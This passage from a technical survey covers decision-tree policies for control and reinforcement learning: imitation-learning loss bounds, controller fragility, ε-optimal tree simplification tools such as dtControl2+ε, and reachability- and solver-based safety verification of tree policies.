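#### Bounds on the loss

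Often the values V and Q are unknown and only an error rate is available. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives bounds for this case. If the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, and the simplified tree disagrees with the original in a share ε of the states that the original visits, then its total loss over T steps is at most T²ε higher than the original's. One factor of T appears because a mistake can happen at any step, and the other because a single mistake can increase the loss at every later step. In some problems the extra loss does grow this fast.

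The bound is often too weak to be useful. A check of 1,000 random states could establish only that the error rate was at most 0.3 per cent. At that rate, the bound allows a loss of 750 in an episode of 500 steps, although the loss cannot exceed 500.

A better bound holds if ε is the error rate in the states that the simplified tree visits. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the original takes over afterwards. By the performance difference lemma, the extra cost is then at most uTε. With the same error rate and u = 10, the loss is at most 15. The value of u is small if the original can recover from any mistake within a few steps. In a task like CartPole, where one wrong push can end the episode, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic in T again.

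Ross and colleagues use this result to justify DAgger, their name for imitation in several rounds with the learner in control. After enough rounds, one of the learned policies does worse than the original by at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is the lowest error rate that any policy of the chosen type could have achieved on average over the states visited in training. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss function, roughly one with a single minimum and no flat parts. Bastani and colleagues point out that decision trees do not have such a loss function, so DAgger is a sensible procedure for trees but lacks this guarantee. DAgger remains a standard remedy for accumulating errors in robotics, according to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026).

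Someone who has already simplified a tree can run the simplified version, compare its action with the original's in every state it visits, and use the measured error rate as ε in the bound uTε. The result is subject to sampling error, but it requires no assumption about how the tree was trained, so the guarantee for DAgger is not needed.

Later research has shown that plain imitation can do better or worse than the quadratic bound suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the lost reward grows at most linearly with T if the learner trains with a different loss function, the same policy applies at every step, and the learner's policy class contains the original policy. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer episodes did not increase the fraction of the total reward that was lost. For simplified trees,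 the policy class usually does not contain the original, because a tree with fewer terms generally cannot reproduce it exactly.

Continuous actions are harder to handle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*) proved that errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems that settle down on their own after a disturbance. In their test system, doing nothing led to larger errors at first but eventually did better than all the learned policies. The proof for stable systems covers smooth policies, so it does not directly apply to a tree whose action jumps at a split condition. For systems that may be unstable, however, they show that no method that learns only from recordings of the original policy can avoid the problem.

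The difficulty arises because the designer doesn't know how the system reacts. Simchowitz and colleagues construct two systems that a learner cannot tell apart from the data, and the right policy for each fails to stabilise the other. A designer who has a model of the system, or can safely run the simplified tree on the real system, can find such failures before deploying the tree.

### Controllers that tolerate almost no rounding

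Control engineers have debated for decades how much a controller's coefficients can change before the system becomes unstable. Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997), in *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, examined controllers from the literature that had been designed by various optimisation methods, and reported that extremely small changes to the coefficients could destabilise them. For one controller, which keeps an object suspended by an electromagnet, they put the tolerance at about 10⁻¹³ per cent. If this were right, even rounding a coefficient to twelve significant digits could make the system unstable.

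Ten years later, Moreira and Basilio recalculated these tolerances in *Fragility problem revisited*. Keel and Bhattacharyya had treated all the coefficients as one vector and divided the length of the smallest harmful change by the length of that vector. The magnet controller's coefficients range from about 1,500 to almost 10¹⁸, so the largest ones determine the vector's length. The smallest harmful change was almost entirely an 80 per cent cut to the coefficient of 1,468. That change is tiny relative to 10¹⁸, but no sensible rounding would cause it. When every coefficient may change by the same percentage, the controller tolerates 6.58 per cent. The original calculation had the same problem as ranking terms by their raw coefficients.

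Not all of the examples were harmless. One controller tolerates changes of only 0.0377 per cent in its coefficients, so rounding them to four significant digits could destabilise the system, while five digits are safe. Its designers had optimised how far the controller's output could increase before the system became unstable. They achieved a factor of 3.5, but as a result a decrease of 0.08 per cent was enough to destabilise the system. Moreira and Basilio show that a controller designed to tolerate both increases and decreases can withstand changes of 14.2 per cent in its coefficients.

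Moreira and Basilio mention other replies with different explanations, based on how engineers build a controller from electronic parts, on repeated roots in the system's equations, and on unrealistic design goals. An earlier reply had also found a calculation error in the controller with the lowest tolerance. The corrected version still tolerates only 0.14 per cent, so rounding to three digits could destabilise it.

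These controllers differ from most tree policies because they have internal memory and up to 15 coefficients that depend on one another. Rescaling a controller's output can also destabilise the system, whereas rescaling a whole split condition has no effect. However, the linear formulas in ORCAID's leaves are controllers in the same sense as Keel and Bhattacharyya's examples. A designer who rounds these formulas should check that the system stays stable both when the output is slightly too weak and when it is slightly too strong.

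## Can a simplified tree come with a guarantee on its performance?

A measured error rate gives only a loose bound on the loss, and it is subject to sampling error. A designer who has a finite model of the system can do better. The model has to list the states, the actions and the probability of each outcome of each action, and is then called a Markov decision process. Once a tree T has fixed the action in every state, only chance is left, and a model checker can calculate the tree's *value*. If the task is to reach a goal, the value Vᵀ(s) is the probability of getting there from the state s. It is 1 at the goal and 0 wherever the tree can no longer reach the goal. In all other states,

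Vᵀ(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, T(s)) · Vᵀ(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The model checker can also calculate V(s), the best value that any policy can achieve. A tree is *ε-optimal* if Vᵀ(s₀) is within ε of V(s₀), where s₀ is the initial state. With ε = 0.001, the tree may fail in at most one more run per thousand than the best policy. If the value is an expected reward or cost, ε is in the same units.

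This makes it possible to simplify a tree quite recklessly and calculate the loss afterwards.

### Earlier ways to shrink a tree

Some methods need no such calculation because they keep a guarantee at every step. *SOS* (2019) presents *safe pruning*, which works on trees whose leaves hold sets of safe actions. It merges two sibling leaves into one that holds only the actions safe for both. The result is always safe, and the more actions the original tree permits, the more leaves can merge. But the guarantee covers only safety, so the cruise-control tree that always brakes would satisfy it.

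Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2015), in *Counterexample Explanation by Learning Small Strategies in Markov Decision Processes*, accepted slightly worse performance to get a smaller tree. They wanted to show engineers how a faulty protocol can reach an error, so the "goal" of their policies was the error. A simple policy that causes the error slightly less often than the best one is more useful for debugging than a huge optimal one. They defined the importance of a state as the probability that a run passes through it, given that the run reaches the goal. To estimate this, they simulated 10,000 runs and put each state into the training data as often as runs that reached the goal had visited it. They pruned the tree as far as they could while keeping the relative error below 1 per cent. For a protocol with about 10¹³ states, this gave a tree with 19 nodes and a relative error of 0.7 per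 cent.

Simulation can miss a state that matters. If the tree then fails the check, the user has to start again with other settings.

Another approach is to limit the size of the tree and look for the best tree within that limit. Ordinary tree-building algorithms choose one split at a time, and *SPOT* (2025) notes that the result can be arbitrarily bad in some cases. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) instead writes the whole problem as a mixed-integer linear program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, and maximises the discounted return under the size limit. The user sets the limit and has to accept whatever loss of performance comes with it.

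The tool dtPAYNT also looks for the best tree up to a given depth. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a maze in which every move has a 10 per cent chance of going wrong. The best policy reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average, but any tree that represents it has a depth of at least 4. The best tree of depth 2 averages 13.3 steps. It steers the robot away from a staircase-shaped part of the maze, but chooses poor moves if the robot slips into it.

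To find such trees, dtPAYNT starts with the set of all trees of the given shape and computes the best policy that uses only actions some tree in the set could choose. If this policy is no better than the best tree so far, the program discards the whole set. If one of the trees represents the policy exactly, that tree becomes the new best. Otherwise the program splits the set in two and repeats this on each half. The search is exhaustive in principle, but it usually hit the 20-minute limit that Andriushchenko and colleagues set. When time runs out, the program returns a tree whose value is known, but it has not proved that no better tree of that depth exists.

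dtPAYNT can also replace parts of an existing tree. In a model with 1.5 million states, this cut a tree from 236 inner nodes to 22 at a loss of less than 1 per cent. Andriushchenko, Ceska and colleagues (2025), in *Symbiotic Local Search for Small Decision Tree Policies in MDPs*, turned this idea into a separate tool, dtNESt, which alternates between learning a tree and searching for smaller versions of its parts.

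### How dtControl2+ε works

With dtControl2+ε, the user sets the permitted loss, ε, and the program looks for a small tree. Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026) built it as an extension of dtControl 2.0 and describe it in *dtControl 2+ε*. The user also supplies a model and an objective. The program passes the model to the model checker Storm, which computes the best achievable value of the objective and an optimal policy.

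The program then works out which other actions are just as good, because a tree can be smaller when it can choose among several actions. If the objective is only to avoid failure, the program can keep every action with the best value. If the policy has to reach a goal, keeping all of these actions could produce a tree that waits forever, a problem that Ashok and colleagues had pointed out. The program therefore keeps an action only if it has the best value and some chance of bringing the system closer to the goal. Where all actions have the same value, it also allows a random choice, because this eventually makes progress. For example, a tree that chooses at random between waiting and moving on reaches the goal with certainty.

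Next, the program deletes states in which the decision cannot matter, or can matter only a little. It deletes a state if one of the following holds:

- No policy that uses the remaining actions can reach the state from s₀.
- All the actions available in the state are among those the program has kept.
- The system will certainly pass through one particular later state, whatever the policy does until then. For reward objectives, the reward on the way must also be the same.
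- The best and the worst possible behaviour from this state on differ in value by less than ε.

Kinská and colleagues prove that every policy that agrees with the remaining data is ε-optimal. The losses from the last rule do not add up when a run passes through many such states, because the rule limits the loss over the whole rest of the run. Up to the first such state, the policy does as well as an optimal one. From there on, even the worst behaviour loses less than ε in total, including any mistakes in later states of the same kind. The bound uTε, by contrast, grows with the length of the episode. On average, the deletions left less than 1 per cent of the model's states.

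The program builds a tree from these states. Besides the usual splits, it tries conditions from the model's description. It stops splitting early if most of the states at a node have the same action, and then chooses the leaf's action by a vote weighted by each state's importance. Finally, it prunes trees with fewer than 50 nodes. For every test that leads directly to two leaves, it tries replacing the test with a single leaf and uses Storm to compute the value of the resulting tree. It keeps the replacement with the smallest loss and repeats this until any further cut would push the loss above ε.

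#### Safe and aggressive steps

Kinská and colleagues call the deletions *safe* because the proof limits the loss before the tree is built. They call early stopping and pruning *aggressive* because these methods choose actions by vote. The vote can pick the wrong action for the one state where the right action is vital, so the loss could be any size.

The final check keeps the aggressive steps from breaking the guarantee. Storm calculates the value of the finished tree, and if the loss is above ε, the program lowers the threshold for early stopping and builds a new tree. After at most six attempts the threshold is zero, so the tree agrees with all the remaining data and the proof applies to it. Rejected trees waste some computing time. Unlike dtControl's check against the table, this check rejects only changes that lower the value by more than ε.

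A designer could also use this check after dropping a term from an oblique condition, by having the model checker calculate the value of the shortened tree. Kinská and colleagues measure a tree's size only by its number of nodes, although they note that complicated conditions also make a tree harder to understand.

### A robot on a hillside

In the paper's example, a robot on a grid has to reach a place that needs repair without hitting an obstacle. It can move in four directions, but the grid is on a slope, so each move has a 10 per cent chance of sending it one cell south instead.

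dtControl 2.0 represents the optimal policy in a tree with 33 nodes. The safe reductions shrink it to 21 nodes with no loss at all, partly because the optimal policy never enters the leftmost column, so the tree needs no decisions there. With ε = 0.001, the tree has five nodes: two tests and three actions. The robot goes up to the top edge, then right to the side, then down.

In some places, the five-node tree sends the robot up where moving right would be safer, so the robot can slide several times and end up in an obstacle. A single slide usually just delays the robot, since it climbs back up, and three slides in a row have a probability of only 0.1³ = 0.001. Together, such accidents lower the chance of success by at most 0.001.

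### Results on 38 benchmarks

Most of the test models had between 40,000 and 500,000 states. Kinská and colleagues ran twelve versions of their method on each and kept the smallest tree. They consider trees with up to 15 nodes understandable. The program produced trees this small on 15 benchmarks with ε = 0, on 28 with ε = 10⁻⁶ and on 30 with ε = 0.01. The increase from 15 to 28 is partly due to rounding errors, which kept the program from producing any result on ten benchmarks with ε = 0.

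With ε = 0.01, 18 of the 38 trees had only one node. Such a tree always names the same action, and when that action is unavailable, the system picks an available one at random. Often the small size is due more to the model than to the method. In a protocol in which ten processes pass tokens around until one is left, dtControl 2.0 needed 1,317 nodes and dtNESt 719. But the protocol always succeeds, whatever the policy does, which would be hard to notice in a tree with 1,317 nodes. The policy also makes no difference in three other benchmarks.

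In other models the policy does matter, but the tree still shrinks a lot. In one benchmark, the goal is to find the fastest way to let two stations send messages over a shared line. dtControl 2.0 needed 125 nodes, dtNESt needed 25, and dtControl2+ε with ε = 10⁻⁶ needed five. With ε = 0.01, the branch for collisions disappears and three nodes are left.

dtPAYNT solved only 15 of the benchmarks, and its tree was larger in nine of them. Some of its trees were not even as small as possible, which Kinská and colleagues put down to an internal time limit or a bug. dtNESt was the strongest competitor, but dtControl2+ε found trees at most half as large on 23 benchmarks. This comparison favours the new tool somewhat, since it reports the best of twelve attempts and dtNESt always ran with ε = 0. (It mostly crashed with larger values.) With three attempts and the same total time as dtNESt, dtControl2+ε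 still usually found smaller trees. A reimplementation of the method by Brázdil and colleagues never beat the best of the twelve, and some of its trees lost more than ε.

### What ε does not cover

The guarantee holds for the initial state, and a tree can do much worse in states that it rarely reaches. Suppose a run reaches the state s with probability q. If the best policy took over there, the value from s₀ would rise by q times the tree's loss in s. The result cannot be better than the optimum, so

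q · (V(s) − Vᵀ(s)) ≤ ε.

With ε = 0.001, the robot's chance of success can be at most 0.002 below the optimum in a cell that it enters on half of its trips, but it may fail every time in a cell that it enters on one trip in a thousand. Similarly, with 100 equally likely starts, an average loss of 0.001 could mean a loss of 0.1 from one of them and none from the others. The model checker calculates the value in every state, so designers can look up the loss wherever it matters to them instead of relying on this bound.

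ε sets no limit for states that the tree never reaches. If someone puts the robot in the leftmost column, the tree still outputs an action, but the program has deleted the information about which actions are good there.

The calculation also assumes that the software picks an action at random whenever the tree selects one that is unavailable. If the software waits instead, the calculated value may be wrong. Users who cannot allow random actions can switch off the reductions that depend on them, but this makes the tree larger.

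The guarantee also does not cover errors in the model. If the slope is more slippery than expected and the robot slides 20 per cent of the time, three slides in a row become eight times as likely, and the five-node tree may lose more than 0.001. The program can save a tree in a form that works with other versions of the model, so users can test it with several slide probabilities.

Some models are too large to check. *1–2–3–Go! Policy Synthesis for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes via Decision-Tree Learning* (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) solves small versions of a model, such as a protocol with few participants, and learns a tree that also works for larger versions. The tree was close to optimal in most of the tests, but there is no guarantee for the largest versions because nobody can calculate their optimum.

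If there is no model, a program can still try out trees on the system itself or on a simulator. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2025) does this for systems without randomness. Its program goes through all trees of a given size and skips those that would produce a run it has already seen. For example, if raising a threshold from 1 to 2 would not change the test's outcome in any state of the last run, the new tree would produce the same run, so the program skips it. The program finds the tree that reaches the goal fastest, but only for the starting states it has tried and for thresholds on a fixed grid.

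### How to choose ε for a safety requirement

The allowance ε is absolute, so even a small value can permit a large relative increase in the probability of failure. If the best policy fails with probability 0.00001, a tree with ε = 0.01 may fail with probability 0.01001, about a thousand times as often.

Brázdil and colleagues tested a protocol for choosing network addresses in which even the most damaging policy has only a 0.009 probability of causing an address conflict. With ε = 0.01, every tree would count as near-optimal, including one that never causes a conflict and so gives no information about the bug. The pruning step in dtControl2+ε returns a trivial single-node tree whenever the best value is below ε, so such a tree can mean either that the decisions hardly matter or that ε was too large. Brázdil and colleagues avoided this by limiting the relative error to 1 per cent, which here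 means an ε of 0.00009, and obtained a tree with seven nodes.

For a safety property, ε should come from the requirement. If a system may fail at most once in a million runs and the best policy fails with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁷, then ε can be at most 6 × 10⁻⁷. Multiplying ε by the number of runs gives the number of additional failures it allows. For a fleet that makes 100,000 trips a day, ε = 0.01 allows up to 1,000 additional failures a day, while ε = 10⁻⁸ allows about one every three years. The model checker's numerical error has to be well below ε for the comparison to be meaningful.

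Only ε = 0 works if the best policy already uses all the permitted risk, or if failure must be impossible. If the tree has exactly zero probability of failing from s₀, it also has zero probability of failing from every state it can reach, however rarely, which is not guaranteed for any positive ε.

Rounding errors made dtControl2+ε stop on the ten benchmarks without a result. When Storm rechecked the policy it had returned as optimal, the policy missed the best value by more than 10⁻¹⁴. But a program does not need exact probabilities to find out whether failure is possible at all. It can follow every transition that the tree allows and check whether any path leads to a failure.

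Designers can also treat safety and performance separately by first removing all unsafe actions from the model and then using a positive ε for a performance measure such as travel time. The software that runs the tree then needs a list of the safe actions in each state, because the tree may select an action that the designers removed. Without that list, the designers have to check the finished tree for possible failures before using it.

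## How is a decision tree policy proved safe?

When a system has finitely many states, a program can follow every transition that a tree allows and look for a path to a failure. The position and speed of a real car can take infinitely many values, so a program cannot follow the states one by one, but it can follow whole sets of them. König, Marton and colleagues (2026) do this in *VESPA*, a method for checking and repairing tree policies. They prove two kinds of property, neither of which involves probabilities:

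- *Safety:* from every start state, the system stays in a given safe set at every step up to a horizon n.
- *Reaching a goal:* from every start state, the system enters a given goal set at some step no later than n.

For CartPole, the safe set is defined by the game's usual limits on the cart's position and the pole's angle. For Mountain Car, the goal is to reach position 0.45. The horizon is 200 steps in both tasks. A tree that fails from even one start state does not have the property, however good its average return is.

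### One step of the proof

The technique is called *reachability analysis*. After each step, the program holds a collection of sets that together contain every state the system could be in. In the simplest version these sets are boxes, and a box is just a lowest and a highest value for every variable. To advance by one step, the program does the following:

1. It cuts each box along the boundaries of the tree's leaves, so that every piece has a single action.
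2. It applies that action to the piece, putting ranges instead of single numbers into the equations of motion.
3. It encloses the result in a new box.
4. It discards duplicates, and boxes that lie inside another box with the same action.
5. It checks whether any box extends beyond the safe set.

If no box has left the safe set after n steps, the tree is proved safe. If the task is to reach a goal, the program sets aside every box that lies entirely inside the goal, and the proof succeeds when no boxes are left.

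The shortened Mountain Car rule "accelerate right if v ≥ −0.0002" makes a small example. When the car accelerates right, the equations are

v′ = v + 0.001 − 0.0025 cos(3x) and x′ = x + v′.

At the start, x is between −0.6 and −0.4 and v is zero. The tree assigns the action "right" to every state in this box, so the box needs no cut. Over this range, cos(3x) lies between −0.227 and 0.362, so the new velocity is between 0.0001 and 0.0016 and the new position is between −0.5999 and −0.3984.

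This box contains more than the true set of states because it does not record how position and velocity are related. For example, it includes a car at −0.3984 with a velocity of 0.0016, but the car furthest to the right is the slowest one, with a velocity of 0.0001.

### Why enclosing too much can cause false alarms

The surplus states cannot invalidate a proof of safety, because every real state is inside some box. If all the boxes are safe, all the real states are too. König and colleagues also round the limits of every box outwards, so rounding errors can only make a box larger.

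An "unsafe" verdict is less reliable, because the states outside the safe set may be ones that no real run reaches. In the Mountain Car example, no real car rolls back before about step 38, but a single box covering all start positions already contains velocities below −0.0002 at step 9. The program then cuts the box and accelerates one part to the left, although no real car is in that part. These low velocities appear because the box combines the highest position with the lowest velocity at every step, and a car high on the right slope loses speed quickly.

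Researchers call this accumulation of errors the *wrapping effect*. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) recommends dividing the start states into smaller sets and checking each one separately. Ideally, all the states in a small set cross a boundary of the tree at the same step, so the program never has to cut the set. König and colleagues divide the start positions for Mountain Car into 16,384 intervals.

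They also found that in a single step of CartPole, a box is typically at most 0.02 per cent wider than it needs to be. The excess matters more when it pushes a box slightly across a leaf boundary, because the program then has to follow an extra piece with a different action. In 21 cases where a CartPole tree had failed the check, they split the start states responsible into 16 smaller boxes. In 16 of the 21 cases, every smaller box stayed safe past the step where the original had failed, so the failure at that step was a false alarm.

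False alarms were rare for Mountain Car. In a separate test with wider intervals, 2,737 intervals had no proof. König and colleagues simulated 1,024 episodes from each of these intervals. In 2,698 of the intervals, they found at least one episode where the car missed the goal, so at most 39 of the alarms were false.

### Why single-variable splits are easier to check

In an axis-aligned tree, the path to a leaf only sets lower and upper limits on individual variables, so the leaf's region is a box. The overlap of two boxes is also a box, so the first step of the procedure is exact.

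An oblique split cuts a box at an angle. Before its position term was removed, the Mountain Car rule was "accelerate right if v ≥ 0.0089x + 0.0042". Consider a box with positions from −0.6 to −0.4 and velocities from −0.002 to 0.002. The boundary runs from a velocity of −0.0011 on the left edge to 0.0006 on the right edge. Neither piece is a box, so the program has to enclose each piece in a new box, and the two new boxes overlap in about 44 per cent of the original. The program then has to follow both actions from every state in the overlap, although the policy takes only one.

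The shortened rule splits the same box exactly into velocities below −0.0002 and velocities of −0.0002 or above. Dropping terms until one variable remains can therefore reduce the computation a proof needs, and sometimes makes an otherwise impossible proof possible. The proof applies to the shortened rule, so that rule has to control the car.

Reducing a split from eight terms to two does not make the cuts exact, because the boundary still runs at an angle. A staircase of single-variable tests in place of the oblique split would make every cut exact but add leaves. The battery-powered heater needed 18 tests in place of one, and each additional leaf can cut a box into more pieces.

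Other shapes can represent slanted pieces. A polyhedron, a shape with flat sides, remains a polyhedron after any linear cut, but each cut can add a side, and nonlinear equations of motion bend the sides. *Zonotopes* are symmetric shapes such as parallelograms. Linear equations of motion map a zonotope exactly to another zonotope, which preserves relationships such as that between position and velocity. But if a split cuts a zonotope, the resulting pieces are usually not zonotopes, even if the split tests only one variable.

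Whether zonotopes or boxes are better depends on where most of the error arises. König and colleagues use zonotopes for Mountain Car, where position and velocity are closely linked, and boxes for CartPole, where the policy changes direction so often that most of the error would come from cutting.

A change of variables can sometimes help as well. Schilling and colleagues allow a tree to test transformed quantities, such as the cosine of an angle. Similarly, defining the weighted sum in an oblique split as a new variable would make the split axis-aligned. This is practical for one split, but a tree with a hundred oblique splits, each with different weights, would need a hundred extra variables.

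### Proofs by solver

Another approach is to write the whole question as a logical formula instead of following sets. A solver such as Z3 then either finds values that satisfy the formula or proves that none exist. Bastani and colleagues used this approach in 2018 with trees from VIPER, their method for training trees to imitate a network using weighted states. The formula describes a start state, the tree's action at every step, the resulting motion and a failure at the end. If no values satisfy the formula, no failure is possible.

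Their toy version of Pong suits this method because the ball moves in straight lines, so everything in the formula is linear. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves vertically by at least one unit per step. If the paddle never misses, a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen is back there within 40 steps. Proving that the ball returns within 40 steps from every such start is enough to cover a game of any length, because the same argument then applies to the next 40 steps, and so on.

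Z3 first found the start positions near the edge of the screen from which the 31-node tree can miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues added a test at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in those cases. Z3 then proved that the altered tree never loses. Lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9 also removed the fault. Each check took less than five seconds.

Their proof for CartPole was much weaker. The tree had a single test and was supposed to keep the pole upright while moving the cart to the right. Bastani and colleagues replaced the equations of motion with a linear approximation, which is good while the pole is almost upright, but they did not include its error in the formula. They also considered only the first ten steps, or a fifth of a second. Z3 took 1.5 seconds to complete the proof.

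Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove that a tree returns the pole to the upright position and keeps it there. Their original tree earned the full return but did not have this property, because the reward only requires that the pole does not fall. A tree trained to imitate a classical controller did better. Such a proof uses a *Lyapunov function*, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases as the system moves. They found one in 3.9 seconds for the linear formula in the leaf around the upright position. It covers all states in which every variable is within 0.03 of zero, again for an approximation of the equations. The proof also requires the state to stay in this leaf on its way to the target.

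Solvers can handle oblique splits without special difficulty because comparing a weighted sum with a threshold is a linear inequality. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree Controllers*, converted networks into oblique trees that choose the same action in every state. Verifying the tree was up to 21 times faster than verifying the network on Mountain Car, and twice as fast on CartPole. However, the formula grows with the horizon. A tree with 16 leaves allows 16 sequences of leaves after one step and 16¹⁰, about a trillion, after ten. Solvers can rule out most of these sequences early, but they aren't guaranteed to do so.

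### Policies that add up many trees

In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024) verify policies in which every action has its own set of trees. Each tree outputs a number, and the policy chooses the action whose trees have the highest total. They sort the states into groups according to a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a truck is loaded. For each pair of groups, a solver determines whether the policy can move the system from some state in one group to some state in the other.

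If no chain of such moves leads from a start state to an unsafe one, the policy is safe. If a chain does, it may be a false alarm, because one move may end in a different state from the one where the next begins. In that case, the program adds statements to the list, which makes the groups smaller, and tries again.

Jain and colleagues' solver, Veritas, is built for tree ensembles and accepts only limits on single variables, so they have to translate every other linear constraint into additional trees. For whole-number variables, they add one tree for each combination of values that violates the constraint. If x and y can each be anything from 0 to 9, the constraint y − x = 3 holds for 7 of the 100 combinations, so it requires 93 extra trees. A third variable with ten values would increase the number of combinations to 1,000. Jain and colleagues use this translation for the rules of the system,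 and the splits in their trees test one variable each. If someone encoded oblique splits in the same way, reducing a condition from eight terms to two would mean far fewer extra trees.

Despite the translation, Veritas was at least ten times as fast as two general solvers on all but the smallest problems. The problems included block stacking, deliveries and a logistics task from Airbus. The ensembles imitated neural networks, usually with almost identical actions, and were often orders of magnitude faster to verify. The program proved some ensembles safe within seconds but could not finish verifying the corresponding networks in 12 hours.

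Schubert and Höller (2026) avoid the grouping in *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*. If all variables are whole numbers within known limits, a huge set of states can be represented exactly by a binary decision diagram, a compact graph of yes-or-no tests on the variables' binary digits. Their program computes the states the policy can reach until no new ones appear, so it raises no false alarms. It was faster than Jain and colleagues' method and verified more policies.

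### What happens between two decisions

A tree usually chooses an action at fixed intervals, while the machine it controls moves continuously. A drone can be inside its permitted corridor at every decision and still leave it briefly between decisions. A check that covers only the decision times would miss this.

Schilling and colleagues solved this problem for axis-aligned trees. Their program computes two sets for each interval. The first contains every state that can occur during the interval, and the program compares it with the forbidden region. The second contains the states at the end of the interval, and the program passes it to the tree for the next decision. To keep both sets small, the program represents them as polynomials with an error range. It cuts a set only if the leaves that the set reaches have different actions. Before cutting, it encloses the set in a box, which is the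 main source of error.

The largest example from Schilling and colleagues is a drone with six state variables, controlled by a 177-node tree that imitates a neural network. Their program proved that the drone stays in its corridor and reaches the end within 30 decisions. The paper gives the computing time as 84 seconds in one place and 6.5 minutes in another. Earlier researchers had verified the network itself, but they had to divide the start states into 16 parts, which took 10 to 59 minutes each. For Mountain Car, Schilling and colleagues proved that a nine-node tree reaches the goal within 132 steps from any start between −0.505 and −0.445, which is 30 per cent of the official range.

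A proof can also cover unlimited time. If all the states at the start of some interval already lie within the sets from earlier intervals, nothing new can happen afterwards. Schilling and colleagues found such a repetition for this CartPole tree:

```
if θ ≤ −0.014:       push left
else if ω ≤ −0.201:  push left
else:                push right
```

After half a second of simulated time, the program had proved that the pole never leans by more than 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees). The sets repeat only in the pole's angle and angular velocity, but that is enough to prove this limit because neither the tree nor the pole's equations use the cart's position or velocity. The proof doesn't show whether the cart runs off the end of its track, which would end an episode of the game.

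No algorithm can decide for every tree whether the system it controls will ever reach its goal. Schilling and colleagues proved this by building trees that imitate a simple computer. The state variables hold the computer's memory, and each decision carries out one instruction. If the goal is the state in which the computer stops, predicting whether the system reaches it would solve the halting problem, which is known to be impossible. If the number of steps is limited, an algorithm can decide the question, but it can still take an impractical amount of time.

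### Near-perfect trees without a proof

Safety should be easy to judge by return in CartPole, because the policy earns one point for every step until it leaves the safe set. König and colleagues trained 21 trees with VIPER and 32 policies with SYMPOL, a method by Marton and colleagues. They selected three from each group with an average return of at least 490 out of 500.

None of the six policies could be proved safe for 200 steps. For one, the proof reached only step 27. All six passed a check over ten steps, the horizon that Bastani and colleagues had used.

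A proof can fail even when a tree is safe, because the alarm may be false or the program may run out of memory. König and colleagues therefore looked for real failures by simulating episodes from 100 million random start states. They found failures in two of the six trees, one of which failed from only 12 of those states. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 0.01 per cent chance of including such a start, and the effect on the average return is far too small to measure. Of all 21 VIPER trees, 20 had at least one real failure within 200 steps.

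### Using failed proofs to repair a tree

When a proof fails, it identifies the states that led to the failure, and König and colleagues use them for further training. By the time a CartPole box leaves the safe set, no action can help, so the program traces the box back ten steps. Half of the new training episodes then start in the regions it finds, and half in the usual start states. The program checks the retrained tree and repeats the process if necessary. For comparison, König and colleagues ran the same procedure with only the usual start states.

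| | CartPole: steps proved safe (average) | CartPole: average return | Mountain Car: runs with a full proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 63.8 | 496 | 0 of 60 |
| Retraining from usual starts | at least 85.2 | 477 | 46 of 60 |
| Half the episodes from failed regions | at least 92.7 | 423 | 53 of 60 |

On Mountain Car, the final tree in 53 of the 60 runs provably reaches the goal within 200 steps from every official start position, and the average return rose from 84 to 92. Most of the improvement came from training further and checking again, since 46 runs succeeded without the failed regions. The 60 runs started from only six different trees.

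On CartPole, two rounds of training with the failed regions produced trees that were proved safe for as many steps as ten rounds without them. But no tree was proved safe for 200 steps, and the average return fell. König and colleagues suspect the return fell because the retraining episodes stopped at step 200, while the return counts 500 steps. A policy can learn to survive 200 steps but leave the cart in a bad position afterwards.

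### Limits

The CartPole proofs stopped mainly because they ran out of memory, which ended 40 of the 48 runs that used failed regions. Every cut can increase the number of boxes, so a tree with L leaves could produce up to Lⁿ boxes after n steps. The actual number depends less on the size of the tree than on how often the boxes lie across a boundary, as Schilling and colleagues also observed. Balancing tasks are particularly hard because they stay close to a boundary. König and colleagues needed about three minutes on a data-centre graphics processor for a typical CartPole check. In CartPole, 93 steps cover less than two seconds of balancing.

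The problem also gets harder with more state variables. The examples with continuous motion have two to six state variables, while Half Cheetah has 17. For such cases, *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes methods that only limit the probability of an unsafe action.

Most of these proofs also cover only a fixed number of steps. A tree proved safe for 200 steps may fail at step 201, unless the sets of reachable states repeat or the system keeps returning to its start region, as in toy Pong.

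Finally, the program needs the equations of motion, and König and colleagues assume that these determine the next state exactly, so a gust of wind or a worn motor can take the system outside the computed sets. Designers can allow for this by enlarging every box by the largest error they expect, but larger boxes cross more boundaries, which leads to more cuts and more false alarms.

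## Why must a safety proof use an exact explanation, and when is an approximate one enough?

A safety proof covers one particular policy. Designers who cannot verify a neural network or a large tree might simplify it until a proof succeeds, then leave the original in control. Even if the simplified policy has high fidelity, the proof applies to the original only if the designers can show how the actions of the two policies are related.

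A water tank whose level is either normal or high shows what can go wrong. While the drain valve is closed, a normal level has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming high at each step. When the level is high, opening the valve returns it to normal, and keeping the valve closed makes the tank overflow. The original policy always keeps the valve closed because of a faulty term in its split condition. A designer drops the term because it looks small, and the simplified policy then opens the valve whenever the level is high.

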